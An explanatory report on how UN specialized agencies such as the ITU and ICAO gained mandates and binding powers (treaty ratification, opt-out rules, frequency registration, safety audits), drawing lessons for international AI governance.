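# How UN scientific and standards bodies gained mandates and binding powers, and what this suggests for governing AI

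## What an international mandate is and how a rule comes to bind states

International organizations are bodies that governments set up by agreement to handle matters that cross borders, such as radio frequencies, air routes, epidemics and nuclear fuel. Many belong to the United Nations (UN) system, which consists of the UN and the organizations loosely tied to it. Their powers over governments vary widely. Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) must follow its safety standards or declare where they differ, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews research and gives no orders. People who want international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) have come to refer to both, and commentators have often compared the UN's new scientific panel on AI to the IPCC, as Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues note in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus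 for International Cooperation* (2025).

An international organization's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states give it in its founding text or in later decisions. UN officials also use the word for a single task or responsibility that member states assign, usually through a resolution, which is a text that a UN organ formally adopts (UN News, *A mandate for change*, 2025). Four UN organs have adopted more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946, according to the United Nations' *Mandate Implementation Review* (2025). In the published version of the review, the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, calls mandates "the property and responsibility of Member States". Only governments can grant an organization new powers, though its staff can ask for them.

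A mandate to do something also does not by itself give a body the right to do it to a particular state. An article in the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency's founding treaty, gives it the task of running safeguards, which are accounting and inspection meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. But the same article limits safeguards to projects that the agency assists or supervises, and to cases where states ask for them. Although inspection was part of its mandate from the start, the agency still needed each government's agreement before sending inspectors in.

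A binding rule is one that a state has a legal duty to follow, whether or not anyone can force it to. A recommendation is a text that a body adopts but that states may lawfully ignore. A text's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. For example, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the 1992 Rio Declaration only stated aspirations, while the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong was a treaty.

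### From signature to withdrawal

A treaty creates duties only for states that consent to it. This is the general rule in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which came into force in 1980. The one exception is that a treaty rule can bind other states if it becomes customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do and regard as a duty. A technical standard issued in numbered versions is unlikely to become customary law.

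The process starts when negotiators adopt a text. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority decides to apply a different rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not oblige any state to carry it out.

Governments then sign the treaty. Signing is often enough to bind states to a routine treaty between two countries, but for large treaties it usually shows only that a government intends to continue toward joining. The government must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose from the time it signs, unless it makes clear that it will not join.

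A state ratifies a treaty to formally accept it as binding. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs, as the United Nations Treaty Collection explains. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

Even a state that has ratified a treaty may not have to carry it out yet, because the treaty's provisions generally apply only once it enters into force. Large treaties commonly enter into force after a fixed number of states have ratified them. If the text sets no condition, the treaty enters into force once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound.

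A state can limit its obligations under a treaty with a reservation, a statement made on signing or joining that excludes or changes certain provisions for that state. Some treaties forbid reservations, and no state may make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, other states are treated as having accepted a reservation if they do not object within twelve months. But if the treaty founds an organization, that organization's competent organ must normally accept the reservation, which makes it harder for a state to join on its own terms.

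A state can withdraw from a treaty under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state can leave without that consent only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Most powers that international bodies hold over states rest on treaties that states can leave.

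### Where a body comes from and what that allows

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), ICAO and the World Health Organization (WHO) are specialized agencies. Each has its own treaty and members, and an agreement under the UN Charter links it to the UN. The United Nations' *UN system chart* describes the agencies as "separate and independent". They have their own legislative bodies, staff and budgets, according to the UN Global Marketplace's *The UN System Organizations*. The ITU dates back to 1865, eighty years before the UN. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, can recommend that the agencies coordinate, but it cannot rewrite an ICAO runway standard. An agency's founding treaty can let its members create duties for states through later votes, and every state that joins accepts this in advance.

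The IAEA also has its own treaty, but it is not a specialized agency. Its 1957 agreement with the UN, which the IAEA reprinted in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), recognizes it as an "autonomous international organization". In practice, the difference is that specialized agencies report to the Economic and Social Council, a UN organ that makes studies and recommendations, while the IAEA reports to the General Assembly every year. The IAEA must also report cases of non-compliance to both the Assembly and the Security Council, the fifteen-member organ responsible for peace and security. The Security Council can impose sanctions, and none of the other origins described here provides a standing channel for reporting to a body with that power.

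The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988 without a treaty, so no state ever ratified anything that would let the panel impose duties. The IPCC produces scientific assessments, which are structured reviews of existing research written for governments. Its influence comes from plenary approval, in which member governments agree on the summary line by line. Panels created by existing organizations can act quickly. Velasco and colleagues describe a marine science group that several UN agencies set up, whose 15 to 20 experts can convene fast on a new threat such as ocean plastics. But the group's advice has to pass through all of the parent agencies before anyone acts on it.

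The General Assembly can also create a body by resolution, because the Charter lets it establish the subsidiary organs it needs. But outside the UN's internal business, such as its budget, the Assembly mostly makes recommendations. It has no general power to legislate for states, so it cannot give that power to a body it creates. The standard example of such a body is the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the Assembly set up in 1955. UNSCEAR receives steady funding from the UN's regular budget and reports directly to the Assembly. It evaluates the risks of radiation, while other bodies decide what to do about them. The Assembly also created the UN's scientific panel on AI by resolution, in 2025.

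Velasco and colleagues favor this model, arguing that keeping assessment apart from regulation consistently makes scientific bodies more credible. Their own brief includes a counterexample. An international assessment of agricultural science, which had more than 400 experts and no regulatory power, finished its work in 2008, and the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the result. Velasco and colleagues also claim that bodies of this type have the formal endorsement of all 193 UN members. That goes too far, since the Charter requires only a majority vote in the Assembly, or a two-thirds vote on important questions.

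### Five routes to a binding rule

Suppose engineers write a standard saying that when an AI system causes a serious accident, the government of the country concerned should file a report in a fixed format to a shared register within seven days. The published standard would only be a recommendation. Governments could make it binding in five ways. All five depend on the state's consent, but they differ in how long ago the state consented and how much it knew about the rule at the time.

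The simplest way to bind states to a rule is a new treaty. Suppose governments hold a conference and adopt a convention on reporting AI accidents, which takes effect after forty ratifications. Country A ratifies, country B signs but does not ratify, and country C does neither. Once the convention takes effect, A must report its accidents, but B and C need not. The advantage of a treaty is that every state it binds has read and accepted the rule, but the countries with the most accidents to report may stay out.

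Revision by conference changes a treaty that already exists. For example, the members of an organization for digital services might meet to add the seven-day rule to their treaty. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment does not bind a party that declines it, so state A may be bound by the new text and state B by the old one. Some founding treaties are stricter. Amendments to the WHO Constitution bind every member, including those that voted against them, once two thirds of the Health Assembly have voted for them and two thirds of the members have accepted them. The process is still slow. WHO members adopted two amendments in May 1998 that came into force in September 2005, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution* (1998). An amendment to the IAEA Statute adopted in October 1999 was still not in force in 2024.

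An opt-out rule binds every member unless the member objects, or reports a difference, within a set time. Here the organization's assembly votes for the seven-day standard and its chief official notifies all members. A does nothing, so it has to file. B sends a rejection before the deadline, so it does not. C meant to object but missed the date, so it must file as well. According to a WHO notice published by the Government of Canada, states had 18 months to reject the 2022 changes to WHO's health regulations, which would take effect after 24 months. Any rejection arriving after 1 December 2023 would "have no effect". (Members have since shortened both periods for later amendments.) Because governments are busy and often slow to act, an opt-out rule will usually bind more states than one that requires signatures. It works only where the founding treaty, or a treaty under it, already provides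 for it.

Under adoption by reference, a voluntary standard becomes compulsory because a treaty or another law requires its use. The standard itself does not change. For example, engineers might publish a recommended standard for reporting AI accidents, and a trade agreement between states A and B might then require them to report accidents "in accordance with the international standard". The standard would bind A and B but remain voluntary for state C, which is outside the agreement. If the agreement refers to the current edition rather than a specific one, the engineers can change the legal duties of A and B by publishing an update, perhaps without ever intending to write law.

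The last route is a Security Council decision. Under the Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a single decision could oblige A, B and C to file even if they object to the standard. The Council would first have to determine that AI accidents threaten the peace. It would then need nine votes out of fifteen, with none of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against. No other route can bind so many states so quickly. The Council seems unlikely to use this power for a reporting form, though somewhat more likely after an accident that killed many people.

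### Legal force, checking and enforcement

When people call a rule "toothless", they often mean that it creates no legal duty, that nobody checks whether states obey it, or that nothing happens to states that don't. In practice, a rule can have one of these weaknesses without the others. For example, if state A has ratified the accident convention, it must file its reports and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. That duty is legally binding even if the convention doesn't require anyone to read the reports.

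States must separately grant a body the power to check their compliance. Checking can be as limited as asking governments to describe their own conduct. It can also involve an audit of how far a state carries out agreed standards, or on-site inspections. A body can check how states follow a non-binding recommendation, and a binding rule can go unchecked for decades.

Most arrangements are weakest on enforcement. If a treaty has no penalties of its own, the main remedy for a serious breach under the Vienna Convention is for the other parties to suspend or end the treaty, which in some cases requires them all to agree. This would be close to useless for a register of accidents, since the others would punish A's failure to report by withholding their own reports. Some treaties instead provide for a referral, in which non-compliance is reported to a body with power to act. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*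 describes this process at the IAEA, where inspectors report to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of member states. The Board can make a formal finding and send the case to the Security Council.

In September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to have its resolutions on Iran reported to the Security Council, according to The Express Tribune (2026). It had already found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. Russia and China, either of which can block sanctions in the Council, cast two of the three votes against. So a state may face no penalty even when a competent body finds that it has broken a binding rule. A judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can also go unenforced. If the losing state ignores it, the winner may turn to the Council, which can act "if it deems necessary".

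Calling an organization strong or weak is therefore not very informative unless one specifies which of its powers is meant. Four questions help identify the power: who writes the rule, when it binds a state, who checks compliance, and what happens when a state breaks it.

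## The ITU and binding rules for telegraph, telephone and radio

The ITU's first members were governments that wanted their telegraph lines to connect. Twenty countries signed the International Telegraph Convention in 1865, according to a historical note to the ITU's Constitution (1992). A telegram could cross a border only if both governments agreed on how to run the line and what to charge, so a country that refused to cooperate mostly cut itself off.

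Radio gave governments a stronger reason to cooperate. A transmitter in one country can drown out signals in another, and governments can't stop radio waves at the border. If two coastal stations use the same frequency, nearby ships may be unable to make out either. Each government wanted limits on its neighbors' transmitters and could get them only by accepting limits on its own.

Governments agreed on a separate radiotelegraph convention in 1906. The first table of frequency allocations, which divides the radio spectrum among different uses, followed in 1912. States could ignore that table, according to *Radio Regulations Board (RRB)* (Moron, 2010), a short history by a serving member of the ITU's radio board. Members merged the telegraph and radio conventions in 1932, and the organization took its present name in 1934. It was inactive during the Second World War. In 1947, conferences at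 Atlantic City brought it into the new UN system and created a board to keep an international register of frequencies.

Interference explains only part of what the ITU does. Francis Lyall, a professor of public law at Aberdeen, argued in *The International Frequency Registration Board* (1992) that the laws of physics make only a minimal international system necessary, and that the ITU's much broader one also depends on states believing that it works reasonably and fairly.

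### What binds a member

The ITU now has 194 member states and several layers of rules. Different meetings write them, and they bind states in different ways.

| Text | Who changes it | Whom a change binds |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and Convention | Plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's supreme body, every four years | States that ratify the change |
| Radio Regulations | World radiocommunication conference | States that consent, in some cases by staying silent |
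| International Telecommunication Regulations | World conference on international telecommunications | States that consent, in some cases by staying silent |
| Technical recommendations | Study groups and assemblies of governments and companies | Nobody, unless a law, treaty or contract requires their use |

The Constitution holds the provisions that members expect to last, and the Convention holds working rules that they expect to change more often. If the texts conflict, the Constitution prevails over the Convention, and both prevail over the two sets of regulations. The regulations are still binding. States must follow them in any station they run that offers international services or could cause harmful interference abroad, and must make the operators they license do the same.

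The ITU's rules make a large exception for armed forces. Under Article 48 of the ITU's Constitution, members keep "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". These installations must take measures against harmful interference only "so far as possible".

A state that joins the ITU accepts the regulations already in force, apart from any reservations it has made. Later revisions bind it through a mix of ratification and an opt-out rule. A revision binds the states that notify the ITU of their consent. A state that signed the revision but has not notified the ITU must apply it provisionally, unless it refused to do so when signing. If that state still has not responded 36 months after the revision takes effect, it counts as having consented under the ITU Constitution. This rule does not apply to states that never signed. Signing a revision at an ITU conference is therefore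 a stronger commitment than signing most large treaties, because a state that signs can become bound by doing nothing further.

World radiocommunication conferences use this procedure to keep the Radio Regulations up to date. The Constitution envisages a conference every two or three years, but the last two took place in 2019 and 2023, and the ITU has been preparing the next for 2027, probably in Shanghai. After years of technical and regulatory study, delegates have a few weeks to revise a text that in 2010 ran to 2,197 pages and covered 41 kinds of radio service. Mistakes and vague wording get through. Between conferences, the Radio Regulations Board, made up of twelve elected experts, approves rules of procedure that clarify the text and can correct obvious errors. Moron explains that only the next conference can overturn these rules. In effect, a small expert body writes some of the detail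 of a binding treaty, which governments can review every few years.

The ITU's recommendations, which include its standards on AI, are not part of these binding rules. Some gain force from other sources, such as commercial agreements. A survey of former Soviet countries found that telephone operators there refer to ITU recommendations in their agreements, according to the ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026).

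### How a satellite gains and loses recognition

Suppose a company in country A wants to operate a communications satellite above the equator at 50 degrees east. Only its government can apply to the ITU, by sending the satellite's planned orbit, frequencies, signal strength and service area to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's radio secretariat. In most frequency bands, a government that files later has to coordinate with those that filed earlier.

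The Bureau is supposed to publish the request within four months so that other governments can check it against their own satellites. The ITU's *Minutes of the 98th meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) show that publication was taking about 14 months in March 2025. The Bureau had spent roughly a year writing software to apply the decisions of the 2023 conference, and more than 300 requests had piled up. The wait was still 14 months a year later, according to the ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

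Country B already has a satellite two degrees away, and its engineers calculate that A's signal would disrupt it. The two governments negotiate, and A might agree to transmit at lower power over B's territory or to point its antennas elsewhere. The Bureau can help them negotiate but cannot impose an agreement.

A then notifies the Bureau of the frequencies it will use. The Bureau checks that they fit the international table of allocations and that A has followed the coordination procedure. If so, it records them in the Master International Frequency Register. The entry gives A's satellite a right to international recognition, so other governments must take it into account and avoid interfering with it when they assign their own frequencies. Governments, not the ITU, still assign frequencies, but the register determines whose assignments the others must respect.

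A can also lose its place, because the Radio Regulations generally give it seven years from its filing to bring the frequencies into use. If it misses the deadline, the Bureau suppresses the filing, and A has to start again behind everyone who filed in the meantime. By March 2025 the Bureau had told Indonesia that it would suppress the filing for a network called LAPAN-A4-SAT. Governments can ask the Radio Regulations Board for more time, and the agenda for its March 2026 meeting listed nine such requests, from countries including Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom. A can also lose frequencies that have already been recorded. At the same meeting, the board had before it a request to cancel the recorded frequencies of a small satellite, KSU_CUBESAT.

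The owner of a satellite that loses its entry in the ITU's register loses the protection that made the frequencies worth having, though no inspector switches the satellite off. Lyall noted that the board's approval of a planned system helped in raising money for it, so investors care about the register too. Control over these entries is probably the ITU's most effective power over states, and it works because the entry is itself the benefit and the ITU keeps the register.

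### The rise and reduction of the registration board

Governments created the International Frequency Registration Board in 1947 to run the register, and they gave it unusual independence. A radio conference elected its eleven full-time members by region, according to the ITU's *International Frequency Registration Board (IFRB), 1947-1993*. They were to act as "custodians of an international public trust" and not as representatives of their countries. The ITU paid their salaries, but its secretary-general had no authority over them, and they could take no instructions from governments. Only a conference of all the ITU's members could reverse their decisions.

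The board's proponents had imagined something between the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters and telephone companies, and the International Court of Justice, but it never came close to that. Moron attributes this partly to states' refusal to let it arbitrate the world's frequencies. It could investigate interference only when a government asked, and then could only recommend a solution.

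It still became more active than many expected. According to Lyall, it checked new assignments for conflicts, removed unused ones from the register, brokered compromises and drafted procedures that members mostly adopted. Smaller countries relied on its advice.

At the Montreux conference in 1965, some members proposed abolishing the board. They argued that it had finished compiling the master list of frequencies and that ordinary ITU staff could do the remaining recording. Developing countries led the defense of the board, which they valued as an impartial voice in frequency disputes and a source of independent advice. It survived, but the conference cut it from eleven members to five from 1967, largely to save money.

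The International Frequency Registration Board was challenged again when the ITU reviewed its whole structure after 1989. Critics complained that the board was slow to process notices, and its five members ran their secretariat jointly, which blurred responsibility. In 1991 a high-level committee recommended replacing them with nine part-time members. Lyall assessed the plan just before governments voted on it and found the arguments "finely balanced".

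The argument for a full-time board was that part-time members would presumably hold other jobs in telecommunications, so governments might doubt their impartiality even if they behaved impartially. Lyall thought the board's most important function, though no treaty listed it, was to give countries with less expertise confidence in the system. If that confidence weakened, it would take a long time to recover. Lyall also regretted that the draft no longer required members to have technical training in radio.

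But computers had taken over much of the routine checking, and few people Lyall spoke to thought the existing board was overworked. A part-time board would cost less, so it could be larger and include people from more countries, which might increase trust. Lyall was inclined to keep a full-time board, but an underworked one might fail to attract the best candidates. Lyall concluded that, if forced to choose, the quality of members should matter more than concerns about independence.

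Governments approved the change in December 1992. The new Radio Regulations Board started work in January 1995 with nine members, and a conference in 1998 raised the number to twelve, according to the ITU's *Radio Regulations Board (RRB), 1994-present*. The secretariat moved to the Bureau, under a single director. Board members kept their formal independence and the power to interpret the regulations, but they lost their salaries and now travel to Geneva for a few short meetings a year.

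Lyall's worry had some basis. The ITU covers only travel, subsistence and insurance, so members depend on an employer or their home government for the time to do the work. Moron reports that some got no help after their election and that their work suffered. The reform's supporters had also expected it to clear the backlog of notices. If it helped, the gain did not last. The delays in 2025 were the worst in twenty years, though they had more to do with the Bureau's software and staffing than with the board.

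### The split at Dubai

The International Telecommunication Regulations have been much less successful than the Radio Regulations. They set general principles for international services offered to the public, such as telephone calls. Members adopted one version in Melbourne in 1988, before the internet reached the public, and met in Dubai in December 2012 to replace it.

Some governments wanted the treaty to include articles on network security and spam, but the United States and European countries opposed anything that touched the internet. Ermert (2012) reported in *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution* that even a slight implication for the internet was enough to stop them from signing. Negotiators weakened the text to make it more acceptable to them. The final security article obliged states only to "endeavour" to keep networks secure, and another clause excluded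 the content of communications.

Two votes then broke the deal, although the ITU normally works by consensus. Late on the night of 12 December, the chairman, Mohamed Al Ghanim, asked for a show of name plates on a non-binding resolution about the internet and declared it adopted. New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected. The next day, members formally voted to recognize in the preamble a right of member states to access international telecommunication services. The ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012) records opponents' arguments that human rights belong to individuals, not states, and that a telecommunications conference should not create new ones.

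Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed and 55 did not. The 55 included the United States, the EU countries and Japan, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, pointed out that the signatories represented most of the world's people, and the great majority of those still offline. After delegates held up their name plates late at night, a US industry group had objected that a UN agency in which only governments have a real say should not help run the internet.

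The new duties were so mild that they can hardly explain the refusal. The 55 states were mainly resisting a wider mandate for the ITU. The majority could outvote them on the text but could not bind them to it. Two versions of the regulations have existed ever since, and the 1988 text applies between a state that accepted the 2012 text and one that did not.

Three successive expert groups have met sixteen times since 2017 without settling the matter. The latest group reported in March 2026 that members could not agree on whether having two versions of the regulations was a problem. European governments had surveyed their telephone companies and found none that used the regulations. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a group of mostly former Soviet states, found that its operators did use them, and it wanted a new world conference to revise them. It argued that rich countries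 write technology treaties within their own regional blocs, while most developing countries have only the ITU. The expert group listed four options, from suspending the discussion to holding a conference that might abolish the regulations, and reached no consensus on any.

The question went to the plenipotentiary conference in Doha in November 2026. Two days before it opened, a group of African countries proposed changing how the ITU reviews the regulations, as CircleID reported in *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals ranged from reopening treaty negotiations to ending the review. The conference closed on 27 November with 158 states signing its Final Acts. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what happened to these proposals, and it restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorized users, according to CircleID's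 *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The conference could not have merged the two versions itself, because only a world conference on telecommunications can revise the regulations. Any revisions would again bind only the states that consent.

### When a state breaks the radio rules

Nearly every state accepts the Radio Regulations, but the ITU can do little to a government that ignores them. Members agree to inform one another about infringements. They can take a dispute to arbitration, though only states that have joined a separate protocol must accept compulsory arbitration. Under the ITU's Constitution, a state can lose its vote for falling two years behind on its dues, but there is no such penalty for jamming a neighbor's radio signals.

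In his welcoming remarks to the board in March 2025, Mario Maniewicz, the Bureau's director, said that interference with satellite navigation had got worse and that governments were frustrated that nothing happened. He said he had repeatedly told them that the ITU community and the board could not enforce the rules, and that it was up to member states to obey them.

Satellite-navigation systems such as GPS guide aircraft and ships. A jammer drowns out their signals, and a spoofer transmits false ones that can make a receiver miscalculate its position. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania complained to the board about interference from Russia, and measurements traced the source to Russian territory. In July 2025 the board concluded that Russia was causing the interference deliberately, to protect its own infrastructure. It added that a war between two countries could not justify endangering lives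 in other countries, according to the ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service (RNSS)*.

This was a blunt finding against a powerful state, and it suggests that part-time members can be more independent than Lyall feared. But it did not stop the jamming, and by March 2026 the interference had spread to mobile phone services in some areas. Latvia had received no reply to its reports, though Russia had held a meeting with Lithuania. The board had gone from "urging" Russia to comply to "strongly urging" it, and had created a public web page about the cases. The board sided firmly with Article 45, which forbids harmful interference by all stations "whatever their purpose", but Article 48 leaves room for a legal argument because it gives military stations wide freedom.

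A similar case in the Middle East ended better. Jordan and then Egypt reported interference from Israel, which at first said it could find no matching source. The Bureau brought the three governments together in July 2025. Israel then committed to transmitting only against imminent and verifiable threats to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. No new complaints had arrived by the board's 100th meeting later that year, and the board considered the cases resolved. The ITU's procedure can evidently help when a government is willing to compromise. Similarly, Moron wrote in 2010 that the board could settle most conflicts but had practically no means of resolving those involving politics.

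Disputes can drag on even between friendly countries. Italian radio stations have long interfered with stations in neighboring countries, including France and Slovenia. In early 2026 most of the affected countries still saw no progress, though the Bureau's director had written to Italy's foreign ministry. Italy's own report to the board described steps it was taking to avoid legal action by the European Commission, which has powers to enforce EU law that the ITU lacks for its own regulations.

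Iran complained that Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX, was operating on its territory without permission. The complaint was about a government's control over communications inside its borders, which the Constitution recognizes as a sovereign right, and had little to do with interference. In October 2023 the board sided with Iran. It asked the United States and Norway, which had both filed Starlink satellites with the ITU, to take immediate action to disable terminals in Iran (de Selding, *International regulators ask US, Norway to 'immediately disable' Starlink service in Iran*). The dispute was back on the board's agenda in March 2025, with submissions from all three governments, and again in March 2026. The board has no authority over SpaceX and can address only the governments that file for it. Whether the terminals are disabled therefore depends on how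 hard the United States and Norway press the company.

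## ICAO and aviation standards that bind unless a state objects

ICAO's standards get much of their force from other governments, which may turn away aircraft and pilots from a country that falls below them. ICAO itself cannot ground an aircraft, just as the ITU cannot switch off a transmitter. But airlines need other governments' permission to fly into their countries, whereas a jammer can drown out a neighbor's signals without asking anyone.

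ICAO's founding treaty is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, usually called the Chicago Convention. Fifty-two states signed it in Chicago in December 1944, and it entered into force in April 1947. The timing may have helped. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on possible models for governing AI, suggests that formal treaty commitments were more likely to gain support at the end of the Second World War than they are today.

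The Convention created an Assembly, in which every member has one vote, and a Council of states that the Assembly elects every three years. The Council adopts safety standards. It also reports breaches of the Convention to members and decides disputes between them, so states judge one another's conduct.

States kept control of the commercial side of aviation. At Chicago, Britain wanted an international authority to share out routes and flights, while the United States, which expected to dominate the industry after the war, wanted airlines to compete freely. They could not agree, and the Convention instead recognizes each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. Article 6 forbids scheduled international flights into a country without that country's permission, though charter and private flights have more freedom. Since then, governments have mostly traded routes with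 one another in separate deals.

The Council may study the economics of air transport, submit plans to the Assembly and make recommendations on airport charges, but cannot award routes. ICAO still holds a large conference on air transport about once a decade. The latest, in November 2026, drew more than 1,500 people from 154 member states, as Gibertini (2026) reported in *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*.

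This division of powers makes sense. Every country gains if pilots and controllers everywhere use the same signals, and adopting them requires fairly little of a government. But a route is worth money to a national airline, and one country's gain may be another's loss. States also kept military, customs and police aircraft outside the Convention, promising only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when writing rules for them.

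### How a standard takes effect

Article 37 lists eleven subjects for ICAO's standards, from airworthiness to maps, and then adds any other matter concerning the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation that may "appear appropriate". This phrase allowed ICAO to set standards on new subjects without a new treaty. It has since adopted annexes on aircraft noise and on protection against hijacking, neither of which is on the list. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes.

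Suppose investigators keep finding that cockpit voice recorders have overwritten the minutes before an accident, so engineers want them to store more hours of sound. An expert group drafts the text and sends it to the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, governments nominate the commissioners and the Council appoints them, but they act independently and do not represent their countries. The commission reviews the draft, asks states and industry for comments, and prepares a final version with an impact assessment. The process takes about two years from first proposal to adoption, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*.

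The Council then votes on the annex, and Article 90 requires a two-thirds majority, or 27 of its 40 members. Governments have three months to disapprove, or longer if the Council allows it. The text takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's 193 member states disapprove, so a government that does nothing in effect helps it pass. Blocking an annex would take 97 objections before the deadline, which appears never to have happened.

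Changing the Convention itself is much slower, because an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then ratification by at least two thirds of the members. In 2016 the Assembly approved an amendment adding four seats to the Council. It entered into force on 12 June 2026, according to ATC News' *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026). Ratification therefore took about ten years, roughly five times as long as ICAO takes to bring a technical standard from proposal to adoption.

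### Opting out

A state can depart from a standard even after the standard takes effect. Under Article 38, a state that finds it "impracticable" to comply, or "deems it necessary" to have a different rule, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference. If the Council amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has sixty days from the amendment's adoption to give notice or say what it plans to do. The Council then informs all other members.

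A state that objects to a standard judges its own reasons and does not need the Council or the other members to accept them. It can also depart from a single detail of the standard and remain bound by the rest. The WHO's health regulations and several shipping treaties use similar opt-out rules.

ICAO's standards can fairly be called binding, but a state can lawfully opt out of almost any of them by filing a notice. The firmest duty is to report any difference. A government that neither complies nor reports breaks the Convention, though many file late or not at all. A country with no reported differences may therefore have an excellent system, or it may have too few staff to identify and report them.

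Recommended practices are weaker than standards. *Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPS)* defines a standard as something whose uniform application is "necessary" for safety or regularity and to which states "will conform". A recommended practice is only "desirable", and states should try to follow it. Article 38 covers international standards and procedures but does not mention recommended practices, so it creates no express duty to report a departure from one. The same annex often contains both, and the Council can choose the weaker form for a rule that many countries could not yet meet.

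States cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas. In its own airspace, a state may have different flight rules, but it must keep them as close as possible to ICAO's. Over the high seas, Article 12 provides that "the rules in force shall be those established under this Convention", and each state must make sure that aircraft on its register obey them.

Over the high seas, the Council comes close to being a legislature, since 27 governments can write flight rules for the airliners of all 193 member states. States could accept this more easily because no country owns that airspace, so the Council was not displacing any national law, and because aircraft on crossing paths can't safely follow different rules about who gives way. But the high seas are an unusual case, and the same governments insisted on an opt-out for their own territory.

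### What a country loses by falling short

Every aircraft on an international flight must carry a certificate of airworthiness, and its pilots must carry licenses. The country that registers the aircraft issues or validates both. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention obliges other countries to recognize these documents if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airline flying to thirty countries might need thirty sets of approvals.

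Suppose a country decides to license pilots with less training than the standard requires. It can do so lawfully by filing a difference. But under Article 39 it must then list on each license the ways in which the pilot falls short, and under Article 40 the pilot cannot fly internationally without the permission of each country entered, which that country can refuse. A small country with a large airline would be foolish to opt out in this way, while a country whose pilots only fly at home would lose much less.

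The Convention is weaker on how one state can find out what another does in practice. A state may have good laws but no inspectors to apply them. For decades, governments largely accepted each other's certificates without checking.

The United States became less trusting after January 1990, when a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. In 1992 its Federal Aviation Administration began assessing whether other countries' aviation authorities met ICAO's standards. The assessments do not rate individual airlines. If an authority fails, its country's airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. Mexico failed in May 2021, and its airlines could not add American routes until it regained its rating in September 2023.

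The program penalized countries that broke ICAO's rules by restricting their access to the American market, a penalty ICAO itself could not have imposed. It also made one government the judge of all the others. A bad rating matters less to a country with few flights to the United States, and no country can give the United States an equally damaging one. The prospect of more such national inspections probably made an international audit more acceptable to governments that had wanted neither.

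### From confidential assessments to published scores

The Chicago Convention gives ICAO no right to inspect a national regulator. Article 55 lets the Council investigate obstacles to air navigation when a member asks. Article 69 lets it recommend improvements to inadequate airports and other facilities, but a state that fails to make them does not break the Convention.

ICAO therefore began in the mid-1990s by assessing only countries that asked, and it kept the results confidential. The countries that most needed an assessment had the least reason to request one, and other governments could not use the findings to decide whose certificates to trust.

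In 1998 the Assembly resolved to replace this program with regular, mandatory audits of all members, which began in January 1999. ICAO gained this power without amending the Convention. Each government still has to agree to its audit by signing a memorandum of understanding with ICAO that sets the terms. The audits are mandatory in the sense that members collectively decided everyone should agree to them, and a refusal would be conspicuous. The audits first covered pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and from 2005 they covered nearly all the safety annexes.

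Publication came last. At first, other governments received summaries, but the public did not. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to make the results public, and ICAO began publishing them for states that consented. Anyone can now look up a country's score on ICAO's website.

The score is the percentage of applicable audit questions for which auditors accept the country's evidence. The questions cover whether the country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a system for fixing the problems those inspectors find. The world average in the early 2020s was a little under 70 percent, more than twenty years after audits became mandatory. Countries tend to do better on passing laws than on training and keeping technical staff.

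ICAO cannot fine a country for a low score. It asks for a plan to correct the problems, and in the worst cases publicly declares a "significant safety concern". Other governments then decide for themselves how to respond. ICAO declared such a concern about Thailand in 2015, after finding that Thailand's aviation authority had not properly checked the airlines it certified. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until April 2025.

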